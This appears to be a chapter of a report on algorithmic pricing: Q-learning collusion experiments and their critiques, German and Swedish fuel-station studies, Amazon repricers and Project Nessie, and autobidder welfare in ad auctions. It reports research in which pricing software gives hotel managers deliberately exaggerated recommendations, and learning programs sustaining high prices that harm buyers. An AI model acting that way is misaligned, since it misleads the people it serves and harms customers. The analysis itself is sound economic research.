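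Economists usually define tacit collusion as sellers keeping prices high, without communicating, because each would lose more from its rivals' later punishment than it would gain by undercutting them. Under this definition, a supracompetitive price, meaning one above the competitive level, is not collusive unless the threat of such punishment sustains it.

### How patient the sellers must be

In the earlier example with two sellers, each earns 36 a round when both charge the monopoly price of 6, and undercutting to 4.50 earns 40.50 once. Suppose the rival then charges the competitive price of 4 forever. The undercutter can do no better than charge 4 too and earn 32 a round. If δ is the discount factor, staying at 6 is at least as good as undercutting when

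36 / (1 − δ) ≥ 40.5 + 32δ / (1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (40.5 − 36) / (40.5 − 32) ≈ 0.53.

A seller that values a dollar in the next round at less than 53 cents will undercut despite the threat. Economists call this threat grim trigger, because a single cut ends the high prices for good. Milder threats deter only more patient sellers. If both sellers return to 6 after two rounds at 4, the threat works only if they value a dollar in the next round at 67 cents or more. A single round at 4 never deters undercutting, because the undercutter gains 4.50 from the cut and then loses only 4.

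The Q-learning sellers in the 2020 experiment had a discount factor of 0.95, so they were patient enough for either of the threats that can work. The case for worrying about them has four steps:

1. Sellers that learn by themselves end up charging supracompetitive prices.
2. They keep those prices up with threats that they have learned.
3. They learn the threats reliably, and soon enough to affect their owners' profits.
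4. Firms that adopt such software independently may therefore collude without intending to.

The most detailed critique is *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a working paper whose revised version appeared in *Management Science* in 2026.

### How much the list of prices explains

The researchers in the 2020 experiment gave the sellers 15 prices to choose from, 13 of them above the competitive price. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers choosing from this list at random would average a price of 1.70 and a profit gain index of 0.50. With a list centered on the competitive price, random pricing would give an index of about −0.5.

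An index of 0.50 in this market is therefore no evidence that the sellers have learned anything. But the trained sellers reached 0.85, and the researchers' list of prices can't explain that alone, because sellers who hardly valued future profit reached only 0.16 with the same list. The trained sellers did charge high prices, but the profits they made early on, while still choosing mostly at random, depended on the list.

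### Whether threats keep the prices up

With 15 prices, there are far too many possible strategies to check one by one, so Den Boer and colleagues let each seller choose only between the competitive price and the monopoly price. A strategy then specifies a price for each of the four possible combinations of prices in the last round, so there are only 16 strategies.

They found three strategies that each form an equilibrium when both sellers use it, meaning neither seller can gain by switching. The first is to always charge the low price. Under grim trigger, a seller charges the high price only if both did so in the last round. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", it charges the high price if both charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. Under this last strategy, a price cut leads to one round of low prices, after which both go back to the high price.

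In 1,000 simulated markets, 41% ended with win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% with grim trigger and 3.6% with permanently low prices. The other 53% or so ended with strategies that were not in equilibrium, meaning that at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Much of the high pricing therefore happened in markets that were not in equilibrium.

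Den Boer and colleagues also challenge the test in which Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price. Suppose sellers A and B each charge the low price only after a round in which A's price was low and B's was high. If both are charging the high price and someone forces A to cut, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. The cut costs A money, just as it would under collusion. But B could undercut A in every round without A responding, so these strategies are not a collusive equilibrium.

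The example shows that the price pattern is not enough, although forcing B to cut as well would have exposed the problem. Calvano and colleagues also had other evidence. In half of their sessions, neither seller could have earned more by changing its strategy. If a seller could gain by undercutting for one round but still earns the most by not doing so, it must stand to lose more later, and only its rival's response could cause that loss. Threats therefore probably supported many of the high prices in their 2020 study, though we can't tell how many from the averages. In a different simulated market, Werner found that the learned strategies made price cuts unprofitable in 81% of runs with two sellers and 63% with three.

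Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found that the sellers in the 2020 experiment also punish a rival for raising its price, which a seller trying to protect high prices has no obvious reason to do. *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, the experimenters' 2023 reply, points out that grim trigger also punishes price increases, so the collusion can still be genuine, but agrees that the behavior is puzzling.

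### High prices by mistake

The 2023 paper uses the term "spurious collusion" for high prices that persist because the programs miss chances to earn more. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had produced clear cases of it. Some of their Q-learning sellers had no memory of past prices, and others sought to maximize only the current round's profit. Threats could not deter either kind, and the only equilibrium was to price at cost, yet both settled on prices well above cost.

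Calvano and colleagues (2023) trace this to how the programs explored. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had set every initial profit estimate far too high. Each time a program tried a price, the profit fell short of the estimate, so the program lowered the estimate and moved on to another price. It stopped switching when its estimates matched the profits it was earning. Nothing then led it to retry a price that had done badly earlier, when its rival was behaving differently.

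The 2023 paper compares this method with the random exploration of the 2020 experiment. Two sellers of identical products had a unit cost of 1, and customers would pay up to 2. Without memory, sellers that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while sellers with inflated starting estimates stayed much higher. The same difference appeared when sellers had a memory but didn't value future profits. Sellers that explored at random, had a memory and valued future profits earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts. With random exploration, high prices therefore appeared only when threats could work, which is good evidence for genuine collusion in that market.

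Another remedy for spurious collusion is to let a program learn from actions it didn't take. If both sellers charge 6, such a program also calculates that charging 4.50 would have earned 40.50, and updates its estimate for that price. Den Boer and colleagues report that this change led the simulated sellers in Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's study to competitive prices. Calvano and colleagues (2023) reply that the program needs information about demand for this calculation, and that these sellers were also programmed to expect competitive behavior from rivals. They add that genuine collusion still emerged where threats were possible.

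Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise attribute high prices to insufficient exploration. Their programs priced competitively with enough exploration, but prices could stay high when Abada and Lambin restricted it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes these programs as having too little memory to make threats.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how two programs can keep making the same mistake together. Each program has $2 and either keeps it or invests it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by g, a number between 1 and 2, and the programs split it equally. If g is 1.8, each gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when both keep their money. If only one invests, it gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays 20 cents more than investing it, whatever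 the other program does.

The programs use Q-learning with no memory of past rounds, and choose at random 10% of the time. Even so, they invest in most rounds when g is high. While both are investing, each forms a high estimate of what investing pays. Eventually one switches to keeping its money, and the other soon follows. Both now earn $2, so their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They rarely invest during this period, so their estimates for investing stay close to what they were when both were investing. Investing soon looks better again, and both go back to it.

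Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the estimates spontaneous coupling. Each program compares investing when the other invests with keeping when the other keeps, and never properly measures what it would gain by keeping while the other invests. In a simplified version where both programs start with the same estimates, they can stay in this trap unless the share of random choices is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is two-thirds for g = 1.8. Updating both estimates at the same speed removes the trap.

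Coupling also produces high prices in pricing games, and it is a learning failure rather than a threat. Software developers could fix it, but two firms that both profit from it might be slow to do so. A firm that fixed only its own program could gain at its rival's expense, at least until the rival did the same.

### Whether the threats come soon enough

Even where the threats are real, they may come too late to benefit the firms. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1% of total discounted profit. The 2020 sellers needed at least 400,000 rounds to finish learning, and in the first 165 they chose nearly every price at random.

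Learning can't simply be sped up, because a threat works only against a rival predictable enough to respond to it. In the two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only once the chance of a random price falls below 29%. Den Boer and colleagues reduced random pricing at different speeds and counted the markets that ended with that strategy or grim trigger.

| Round when win-stay, lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium | Markets ending with a threat strategy |
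|---|---|
| 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 123,086 | 54% |
| 12,309 | 46% |
| 1,231 | 16% |
| 123 | 1% |

Making the sellers more patient doesn't solve the problem either. A discount factor of 0.999975 would make profits after 400,000 rounds matter, but in the two-price market the share of collusive outcomes fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1. Frick's faster learners, which maximize average profit, solve only part of the problem, because their threats often failed to make price cuts unprofitable.

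A firm also has to choose its software without knowing what its rival will use. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a well-known method that picks prices at random, with higher probabilities for those that have earned more. They used a discount factor of 0.9999, which is realistic for a firm that changes prices daily. The table shows the profit gain index for the firm named in each row, based on discounted profit from the first round on.

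| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Exp3 is the better choice whatever the rival uses, so two firms choosing independently would both pick it, although both would earn more if they both used Q-learning. However, the comparison covers about 84,500 rounds, and at the end the Q-learning seller was still choosing 71% of its prices at random. The result might be different against a Q-learner that had finished training in a simulation.

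The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the sellers in these experiments start at the same moment with the same software, settings and list of prices. It argues that this much synchronization suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, also find that it is hard for all sellers to earn high profits when their settings differ, but report that somewhat more complex programs, which also model their rivals' behavior, can overcome this.

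Den Boer and colleagues expect that someone can build a program that colludes with willing rivals and competes well against the rest. Before calling such a program a practical danger, they would want it tested with random demand that the firms don't know in advance, uncoordinated starting times, and rivals that use other sensible software. They would also subtract what a firm loses while learning from its profit.

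By that standard, the four-step argument fails at the third step for simple Q-learning. The experiments show that programs can learn real threats in a simulated market, but not that firms acting independently would see their programs learn them soon enough to profit. Newer theory doesn't settle whether they would. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a folk theorem for several kinds of learning program, including Q-learning. Folk theorems describe the wide range of outcomes that repeated play can sustain, but a program could still take far too long to reach a profitable one.

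### High prices without threats

A program that doesn't track its rivals' prices can't threaten them, but it can still end up charging high prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai showed this in 2021 with bandit algorithms, which record how much each price has earned. They studied one called Upper Confidence Bound, which scores each price on its past earnings, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and picks the price with the highest score. It makes no random choices, so two identical copies can end up testing the same prices at the same time.

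In the earlier example, such a pair would learn that a price of 6 earns 36, 4.50 earns 33.75 and 4 earns 32. Neither would learn that 4.50 earns 40.50 when the other seller charges 6, because they never charge different prices, so both would rate 6 as the best price. This depends on the programs always choosing the same price at the same time, which is more likely when two sellers buy the same pricing software than when they use different software.

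Arunachaleswaran and colleagues present a harder case, in which neither program is obviously making a mistake. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time does about as well as the best single price would have. The other seller knows this and chooses a fixed mix of prices that never responds to what the learner does.

In an invented example, two sellers have no costs, and one customer arrives each round, buys from the cheaper seller and will pay up to $10. The second seller charges $10 in 40% of rounds, $5 in 30% and $3.90 in 30%. If the learner charges $9.99, it sells in 40% of rounds and earns about $4 a round on average. It would average about $3.49 by charging $4.99 and $3.89 by charging $3.89, so it learns to charge $9.99. The second seller then makes the sale in the remaining rounds, at $5 or $3.90, and earns an average of $2.67 a round. The customer pays $6.67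 on average, although competition would push the price almost to zero.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above the competitive level when one seller uses any no-regret learning algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. They can prove only a small lower bound on prices as a share of the monopoly price, but in their numerical results the share is about 74% or more. They also show that if the learner uses a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, the other seller can use a fixed mix of prices such that neither has a reason to change its program.

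Whether this is collusion depends on what counts as a punishment. The second seller could win every customer by always charging $9.98, but the learner would soon adapt and undercut it. Expecting this discourages the second seller from cutting its prices, just as a threat would, even though the learner is only searching for its own best price. A rule that banned programs from making threats would therefore not prevent these high prices.

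A regulator could test for missed profits instead. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes an audit that checks, for each price a seller used, whether another price would have earned more in the same rounds. The second seller in the example would fail, because it sold nothing at $10 and could have won the sale at $9.98. If both sellers pass such an audit over a long period, prices can't stay above the competitive level. The audit detects high prices whether they come from threats or mistakes, but a seller could also fail it just because its software is bad.

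### People in the same market

Human sellers also collude tacitly, so the harm from pricing software depends on how much higher its prices are than those the people it replaces would set. Werner compared software with people in a market with 60 simulated customers, each of whom buys one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Werner takes 1 as the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 4. The human participants played three games, with new opponents each time.

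| Average market price | People, first game | People, third game | Q-learning programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three sellers | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

The programs kept prices much higher than people did when there were two sellers, but experienced people did about as well as the programs when there were three. The most successful programs used win-stay, lose-shift, charging 4 if all sellers had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the previous round, and charging 1 otherwise. With two sellers, undercutting to 3 raises a seller's profit from 120 to 180, but the following round of punishment costs it 90. With three sellers, the same cut gains 100 and the punishment costs only 60, so one round is no longer enough to deter undercutting.

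People also learned far faster, playing only 53 rounds in total across their three games. With the settings Werner used for the two-seller programs, the chance that a program picks a random price falls to 1% only after about 460 million rounds. Training that long is practical only in a simulation, where Werner trained the programs before testing them against people.

In those mixed markets, replacing one of two people with a program made no clear difference: the average price was 2.61, compared with 2.48 for two people. When a program replaced one of three people, the average price fell from 1.86 to 1.32, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07). One likely reason is that after any price cut, the program returns to a price of 4 only if all three sellers charge 1 in the same round, and people who don't know the rule may rarely do that. With two programs and one person, the average price rose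 to 2.48. Buyers in a three-seller market might therefore gain when the first seller adopts such software and lose when the second does.

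## What pricing software has done in real markets

German gasoline stations offer a real-world version of this comparison, because in some local markets no station adopted pricing software, in some a few did, and in others all did. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government unit, which passes the prices on to apps and navigation systems. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured what then happened to margins, the gap between a station's retail price and the wholesale price.

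### How the German study identified adopters

Stations don't announce that they have bought pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The method uses four markers: how often a station changes its price in a day, how quickly it responds to rivals, and how strongly its prices react to crude oil shocks and to local weather.

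For each marker at each station, the researchers found the week with the sharpest break between earlier and later behavior. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest breaks in at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

Some stations may have met the study's criterion by chance, since every series has a sharpest break somewhere. But most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, just as vendors began promoting the software, and chance wouldn't explain that timing. Strictly speaking, the study measures the effect of an abrupt switch to pricing that looks automated.

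Adopters may also differ from other stations. A manager who buys new software might be unusually capable, or might be reacting to a new competitor, and either could change the station's margin even if the software had no effect. Economists deal with this problem by finding an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other effect on the outcome. Here the instrument is the brand headquarters' decision about the software. Headquarters can subsidize it, as some did earlier with electronic payment, for reasons unrelated to any one station's local conditions. Headquarters don't publish these decisions, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

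The instrument would mislead if brands that bought software changed something else at the same time. Stations without local rivals provide a partial check. A change such as a new loyalty program could raise their margins too, but those margins didn't rise. This check would miss a decision by headquarters to compete less aggressively, because that would matter only where there were rivals. In their January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also tried local broadband quality as an instrument, since most of the software runs in the cloud, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

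### Margins rose only where every station adopted

| Stations | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | Up about 15% |
| Adopters with no local rival | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopt | Up almost 40% compared with markets where none adopt |

A 40% increase in the margin raises the price at the pump by a much smaller percentage. In the 2021 draft, a 38% margin increase in two-station markets came to 3.2 cents per liter, or €1.60 on a 50-liter tank.

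Margins rose only where stations using pricing software competed with other stations using it, which is good evidence that the software weakened competition. Software can also raise margins by forecasting demand better, but that should have helped stations with no rivals and stations that were the only adopter in a market of three.

Clark and Ershov also report that once every station in a market had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This could keep prices high, because undercutting is profitable only until the rival responds. In the earlier two-seller example, if one seller cuts from 6 to 4.50 and the other matches at once, each earns 33.75 instead of 36.

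According to the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software. The researchers take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to undercut. The delay fits that explanation, but a year of hourly price changes is only 8,760 rounds, about 1% of what the Q-learning sellers in the 2020 experiment needed on average. If the German programs did learn to keep prices high, they either learned much faster than those sellers or had already been trained on past data, as vendors say their products are. It may also be that vendors adjusted the settings, or that station owners took a year to notice that price cuts no longer brought in customers.

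### What was inside the software

The researchers can't separate these explanations because they never saw the algorithms. Vendors advertise machine learning, but a one-line rule can match any price cut immediately, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany as early as 2015. Xu notes in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals* that the German results combine all types of automated pricing, both fixed rules and learning programs.

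The researchers also don't know whether rivals bought the same product. If they did, the vendor could have coordinated their prices, which is the accusation in the lawsuits over rent-setting software. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to carry out a census of the software, though they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any vendor or brand.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reads too much into the German results, treating them as a strong sign that the algorithms adapted their strategies in order to collude. It also cites outdated increases of 9% and 28% from a 2020 draft. The published results support the claim that widespread adoption raised margins, but they don't show whether any program learned to raise them.

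Sweden's competition authority could require companies to say which fuel stations used which software and when. Friberg (2024) used this information to study prices from January 2021 to August 2023 in a report for the authority, *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*. A few stations in one chain began using AI in 2022. They then changed prices far more often and by smaller amounts, and their margins were somewhat lower than those of comparable stations. Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* (2025) adds that they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

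This is compatible with the German result, though it looks like the opposite. The Swedish AI stations were trying out the software more or less alone, and German stations that adopted alone didn't gain either. Friberg warns that harm might appear only later, or only when such programs compete with each other. Fixed pricing rules, by contrast, were already common in Sweden, where three of the four big chains used them. In markets with two stations, stations that used rules responded to price cuts faster than stations where staff set prices by hand.

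### A fast seller and a slow one

A fixed pricing rule can raise prices even if only one seller uses it. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows how this can happen when one seller changes its prices more often than another. If the faster seller always undercuts the slower one's price, the slower seller has no reason to cut its own.

Suppose that in the two-seller example the slow seller sets its price each morning, and the fast seller's program then keeps its own price 10 cents lower all day. Without the program, both would charge the competitive price of 4 and earn 32. With it, the slow seller chooses p knowing that its rival will charge p − 0.10, so its profit is

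p × (12 − 2p + p − 0.10) = p × (11.90 − p),

which is largest at p = 5.95. The fast seller charges 5.85. Both prices are close to the monopoly price of 6, and the sellers earn about 35.40 and 36.56.

If the slow seller cut its price by a dollar, to 4.95, it would earn 39.35 as long as its rival stayed at 5.85. But the rival's pricing program immediately drops to 4.85, and the slow seller earns only 34.40. Although the rival always beats its competitor's price, shoppers pay almost 50% more than they would without this rule.

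The fast seller has to stick to its rule for this to work. When the slow seller charges 5.95, the fast seller could earn about 40.28 for the day by cutting its own price to 4.49, but the slow seller would then have no reason to charge 5.95 the next morning. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* describes pricing rules as short-run commitments, because a company may change its prices every hour but its rule much less often.

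A less crude rule can also raise prices. The fast seller could pick its most profitable price each time, which is 3 plus a quarter of the slow seller's price. The slow seller then does best by charging about 4.29, and the fast one charges about 4.07. The increase is small, but both sellers still earn more than 32. As with the fixed mix of prices in the previous section, neither seller has threatened the other.

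In a 2021 working paper, Brown and MacKay studied more than three million prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large online retailers. They found that the retailers updated prices at different regular intervals, and that the faster ones appeared to base their prices on their rivals'. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) describe a shopper who finds the same pack of Allegra for $17, $14 and $13. The shopper buys the $13 pack, confident that the price is competitive, but all three prices may be too high if the cheapest store is following a rule like the one above.

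These data show that the conditions the theory requires exist in a real market. They don't cover a period before the retailers had the technology, so the size of any price increase has to be estimated with a model. In Germany, margins didn't rise when only some stations adopted pricing software, which suggests that one fast seller isn't always enough to raise them. This may be because people at the other stations already changed prices several times a day, so the gap in speed was small.

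Xu studies what happens when one of two sellers with fixed pricing rules switches to a learning program. If the program fully learns its rival's rule, and that rule never sets a price above the program's own, neither seller's price falls and usually both rise. The seller that keeps its rule may gain more, just as the undercutter in the example earns 36.56 and the seller that adapts to it earns 35.40, so each seller might prefer the other to buy the learning software. This result comes from theory and simulation and assumes that the seller with the fixed rule doesn't change it.

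A government might try to remove the advantage of speed by limiting how often prices can change. Germany recently limited gas stations to one price increase a day, at midday, down from seven or eight. DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf, and ZEW Mannheim compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Margins went up, especially on gasoline. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon now can't raise it again until noon the next day, which makes cutting riskier. But the comparison is weak evidence about the rule's lasting effect, because it covers such a short period and a war was disrupting oil prices.

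### Raising a price so that rivals follow

Two programs that both undercut will drive each other down to their minimum prices, as the repricers with the $17 humidifier did. To escape this, some Amazon sellers set their repricer to return to a high price when the price has fallen far enough, or at a set hour of the night, and then wait for rivals to raise their prices too.

Suppose both humidifier sellers have reached a floor of $22. After Amazon's 15% commission and the cost of the product, each unit earns them $1.70. At midnight, one repricer jumps to its ceiling of $35. The other is set to stay a cent below the cheapest rival, so it moves to $34.99. The two then start undercutting each other again. If one of them cuts by a cent every minute, the price takes 1,300 minutes, or nearly 22 hours, to return to $22. The average price on the way down is $28.50, which earns about $7.20 a unit, more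 than four times the profit at $22.

The reset costs little because few people buy humidifiers at midnight. Whether it works depends on the rival's pricing rule. A rival with a price fixed at $22 would take every sale until the resetting seller gave up, but one with an ordinary undercutting rule follows the increase automatically, even if its owner has never thought about raising prices.

In *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022), Leon Musolff documented resetting rules in detailed data on Amazon sellers. These rules produce price cycles that resemble those in Klein's simulation of Q-learning sellers. But a person can choose this pattern in the settings of an Amazon repricer, so the cycles don't prove that any program discovered them.

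The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of using a similar tactic in its own retail pricing. In a suit filed with a group of states in September 2023, it alleges that Amazon used a secret program called Project Nessie to predict which products other online stores would reprice to match Amazon. Amazon then allegedly raised its prices on those products and kept them high once the other stores had followed. The FTC says that Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion, and that Amazon switched it off when public attention was high, such as during Prime Day.

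Amazon replied that the FTC had grossly mischaracterized the program. It said Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. By its account, the program ran for a few years on a subset of products, didn't work as intended, and was scrapped. Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's claims to go ahead in 2024 and scheduled a trial for February 2027, so as of December 2026 the allegations have not been tested at trial.

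Both descriptions could fit the same software. Amazon's would fit if matching had driven a $20 product down to $12, below the cost of supplying it, and the program led prices back to $20, while the FTC's would fit if the program led prices from $20 to $24. Records of Amazon's costs and of prices just before each increase could show which happened more often. Either way, people designed Nessie to predict how rivals would react, so it isn't an example of coordination that emerged on its own.

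### Managers with the last word

Clark and Ershov report that, according to the software's developers, most gas stations let pricing software run without intervention. Many hotels instead use software that recommends a room rate and leave the decision to a manager. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) finds a problem with this arrangement in hotel pricing data.

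Managers don't act on every recommendation because changing a price takes effort. The software's objective doesn't include that effort, so it conflicts with the manager's. Suppose a room is priced at $100, the most profitable rate is $115, and the manager ignores any suggested change of less than $20 (the numbers are invented). The manager would ignore an accurate recommendation of $115 but act on one of $120, which may still earn more than $100. But a manager who notices the exaggeration will start to discount all the recommendations, including the accurate ones.

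Garcia and colleagues conclude that the recommendations are strategically biased and leave hotels with worse prices. They use a model to estimate what hotels could gain by letting the software set prices directly. Here the software gives false information to the user, whereas in the ad auctions described earlier, users could gain by giving false information to their own bidding agents.

The gain from full automation goes to the hotel, and guests might not share it. Managers who respond slowly or ignore the software's advice may make it harder for competing hotels' programs to keep prices high together. The study doesn't settle that, because it covers a hotel's relationship with its software, not competition between hotels.

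### The $23 million book

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fly development. He followed the prices for several days and worked out the sellers' rules. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be the cheaper offer. The second set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy in stock and planned to buy one from the first if an order came in, with the extra 27% covering the cost and some profit.

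Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price stays near the market value. Together, they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.268, in every cycle. A book that starts at $100 costs $126.84 after one cycle, $160.89 after two and more than $23 million after 52. The higher of the two sellers' prices peaked at $23,698,655.93, then dropped to about $106 after someone noticed.

With any two rules of this kind, prices rise without limit if the product of the multipliers is above 1, fall towards zero if it is below 1, and stay stable only if it is exactly 1. A ceiling would have stopped the rise and a floor the fall, but neither seller seems to have set a ceiling low enough to matter.

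The book is hard to classify because its price fits the definition of supracompetitive, yet nobody benefited. In the two-seller example, nobody buys anything at a price of 12, and the profit gain index is −8. Colluding sellers would have stopped long before that. It wasn't a learning failure either, since neither program learned anything, and a faster program would only have reached $23 million sooner. The closest fit is a misspecified objective, but even that is a stretch because the programs had no objective, only an instruction to multiply. The sellers had failed to consider what would happen if the other side was multiplying too.

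### How well each finding identifies a cause

The German study is the best evidence that pricing software raises the prices people pay. It covers the whole country, accounts for the most obvious differences between adopters and other stations, and finds an increase only where weaker competition could explain it. Its main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software.

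Friberg's Swedish study records exactly when each AI station switched, but it includes too few stations to show much about what happens when rivals adopt as well. Musolff's Amazon data show a reset and rivals' response to it within hours, which makes the immediate cause fairly clear, but estimating what prices would have been if nobody had used these rules requires a model. Brown and MacKay's estimate depends on a model even more, because their data show which retailers are fast but not what the same retailers charged when they were slow. The hotel study also needs a model to estimate losses, and it provides evidence about bad advice rather than about prices rising across a market.

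The claims about Nessie rank last for now. The FTC and Amazon agree that the program existed but disagree about what it did to prices. A trial could move the claims well up the list, because Amazon's records could show each price increase and what followed. The textbook doesn't belong in this ranking. The cause of its price is clearer than in any of the other cases, since two multiplications reproduce the prices almost exactly, but it is a single product that nobody is known to have bought at that price.

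## What happens when most bidders are algorithms

In the German study, pricing software raised margins only where every station had adopted it. Ad auctions are already close to universal adoption. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cite an estimate that autobidders handle more than 80% of online advertising traffic, so an autobidder's rivals are mostly other autobidders. Each one reacts to prices that the others help set, and together they can produce results that no advertiser asked for.

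### How much value can go to waste

An auction works well if ads go to the advertisers who value them most. To measure this for autobidders, economists use liquid welfare, which is the most that all the advertisers together could pay for the ads they won without exceeding their budgets or missing their required returns. Each advertiser contributes the smaller of its budget and the value of the ads it won divided by its required return. An outcome is stable if no agent can do better by changing its bids. The price of anarchy is the highest possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare in the worst stable outcome, so a price of anarchy of 2 means that the worst stable outcome achieves half of what was possible.

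Suppose a bakery and a florist compete in second-price auctions. Neither has a budget limit, but each requires a return of at least 1, meaning its ads must be worth at least what they cost.

| | Worth to the bakery | Worth to the florist |
|---|---|---|
| Ad on a baking blog | $1.00 | $0 |
| Ad on a wedding site | $0.01 | $1.00 |

If each advertiser wins the ad it values most, liquid welfare is $2. But nobody else bids for the baking ad, so the bakery gets it for free and can spend $1 more without breaking its return rule. Its agent gains nothing by saving that dollar, so it bids $1.02 for the wedding ad, beats the florist's bid of $1, and pays $1. The bakery gets $1.01 of value for $1 of spending, which meets its target. The florist would have to pay $1.02 for an ad worth $1, so its agent does not outbid the bakery. Liquid welfare is then $1.01. The ratio of $2 to $1.01 is about 1.98, and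 it gets closer to 2 as the wedding ad's value to the bakery shrinks.

The platform loses nothing, since it collects $1 and could not have collected more if each advertiser had won its own ad. The florist loses its ad. The bakery's owner also loses if they want profit, because they paid $1 for advertising worth a penny.

In 2019, Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved that the waste can't get worse than this. When the required return is 1, an agent has no reason to bid less than an ad's value, because any ad it wins below that price helps it meet its target. So when the wrong advertiser wins an ad, it pays at least what the ad was worth to the right one. The value lost on misplaced ads is therefore no more than the advertisers' total payments. The return rule keeps those payments no higher than the value they won, so the loss can't exceed that value either.

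The table gives the price of anarchy for several auction formats when agents have return targets but no budgets. Most of the figures come from the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues.

| Auction | Agents | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Value maximizers | 2 |
| First-price | Value maximizers that choose each bid freely | 2 |
| First-price | Value maximizers that bid uniformly | 1 |
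| First-price | A mix of value and profit maximizers | About 2.19 |
| Generalized second-price, with several slots per page | Value maximizers | No fixed limit |
| Truthful, with some chance for the runner-up | Two value maximizers | About 1.9 |
| First-price, with some chance for the runner-up | Two value maximizers | About 1.8 |

The perfect score for first-price auctions depends on each agent bidding uniformly, with one multiplier for all its ads. Budgets can also prevent a perfect score, because an agent may win nothing with one multiplier and exceed its budget with a slightly higher one. The worst-case waste then grows with the number of bidders.

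Randomization helps because it sometimes lets the runner-up win a close contest, like the one for the wedding ad. In early 2026, researchers still didn't know whether randomization could bring the figure below 2 no matter how many bidders there are.

A platform can also reduce the waste by setting minimum prices based on its own estimates of each ad's value. If it charged the bakery at least 80 cents for the baking ad, the bakery would have only about 20 cents to spare and could win the wedding ad about a fifth of the time. Average liquid welfare would then rise to about $1.80. But the platform could also use its greater control over minimum prices to exploit advertisers.

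### Why a good outcome is hard to find

Many ad markets have several stable outcomes, so a platform might try to steer the agents towards a good one. Any stable outcome has at least half the liquid welfare of the best one. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find one guaranteed to have even slightly more than half. This means no fast method can do so in every market unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

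The proof turns a logic puzzle into an ad market. Some agents end up bidding either very high or close to their values. These two outcomes stand for true and false, and further auctions connect the agents like logic gates. Each condition in the puzzle gets its own bakery and florist. If the condition holds, a rival's bid pushes the price of the baking ad up to about $1, so the bakery has no surplus to put toward the wedding ad and the florist keeps it. If the condition fails, the baking ad is almost free and the bakery wins both ads.

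A market built from a solvable puzzle therefore has a stable outcome with almost no waste. If only a few of the puzzle's conditions can hold at once, every stable outcome wastes nearly half. A method that reliably found outcomes even slightly better than that could distinguish the two cases, which is known to be NP-hard.

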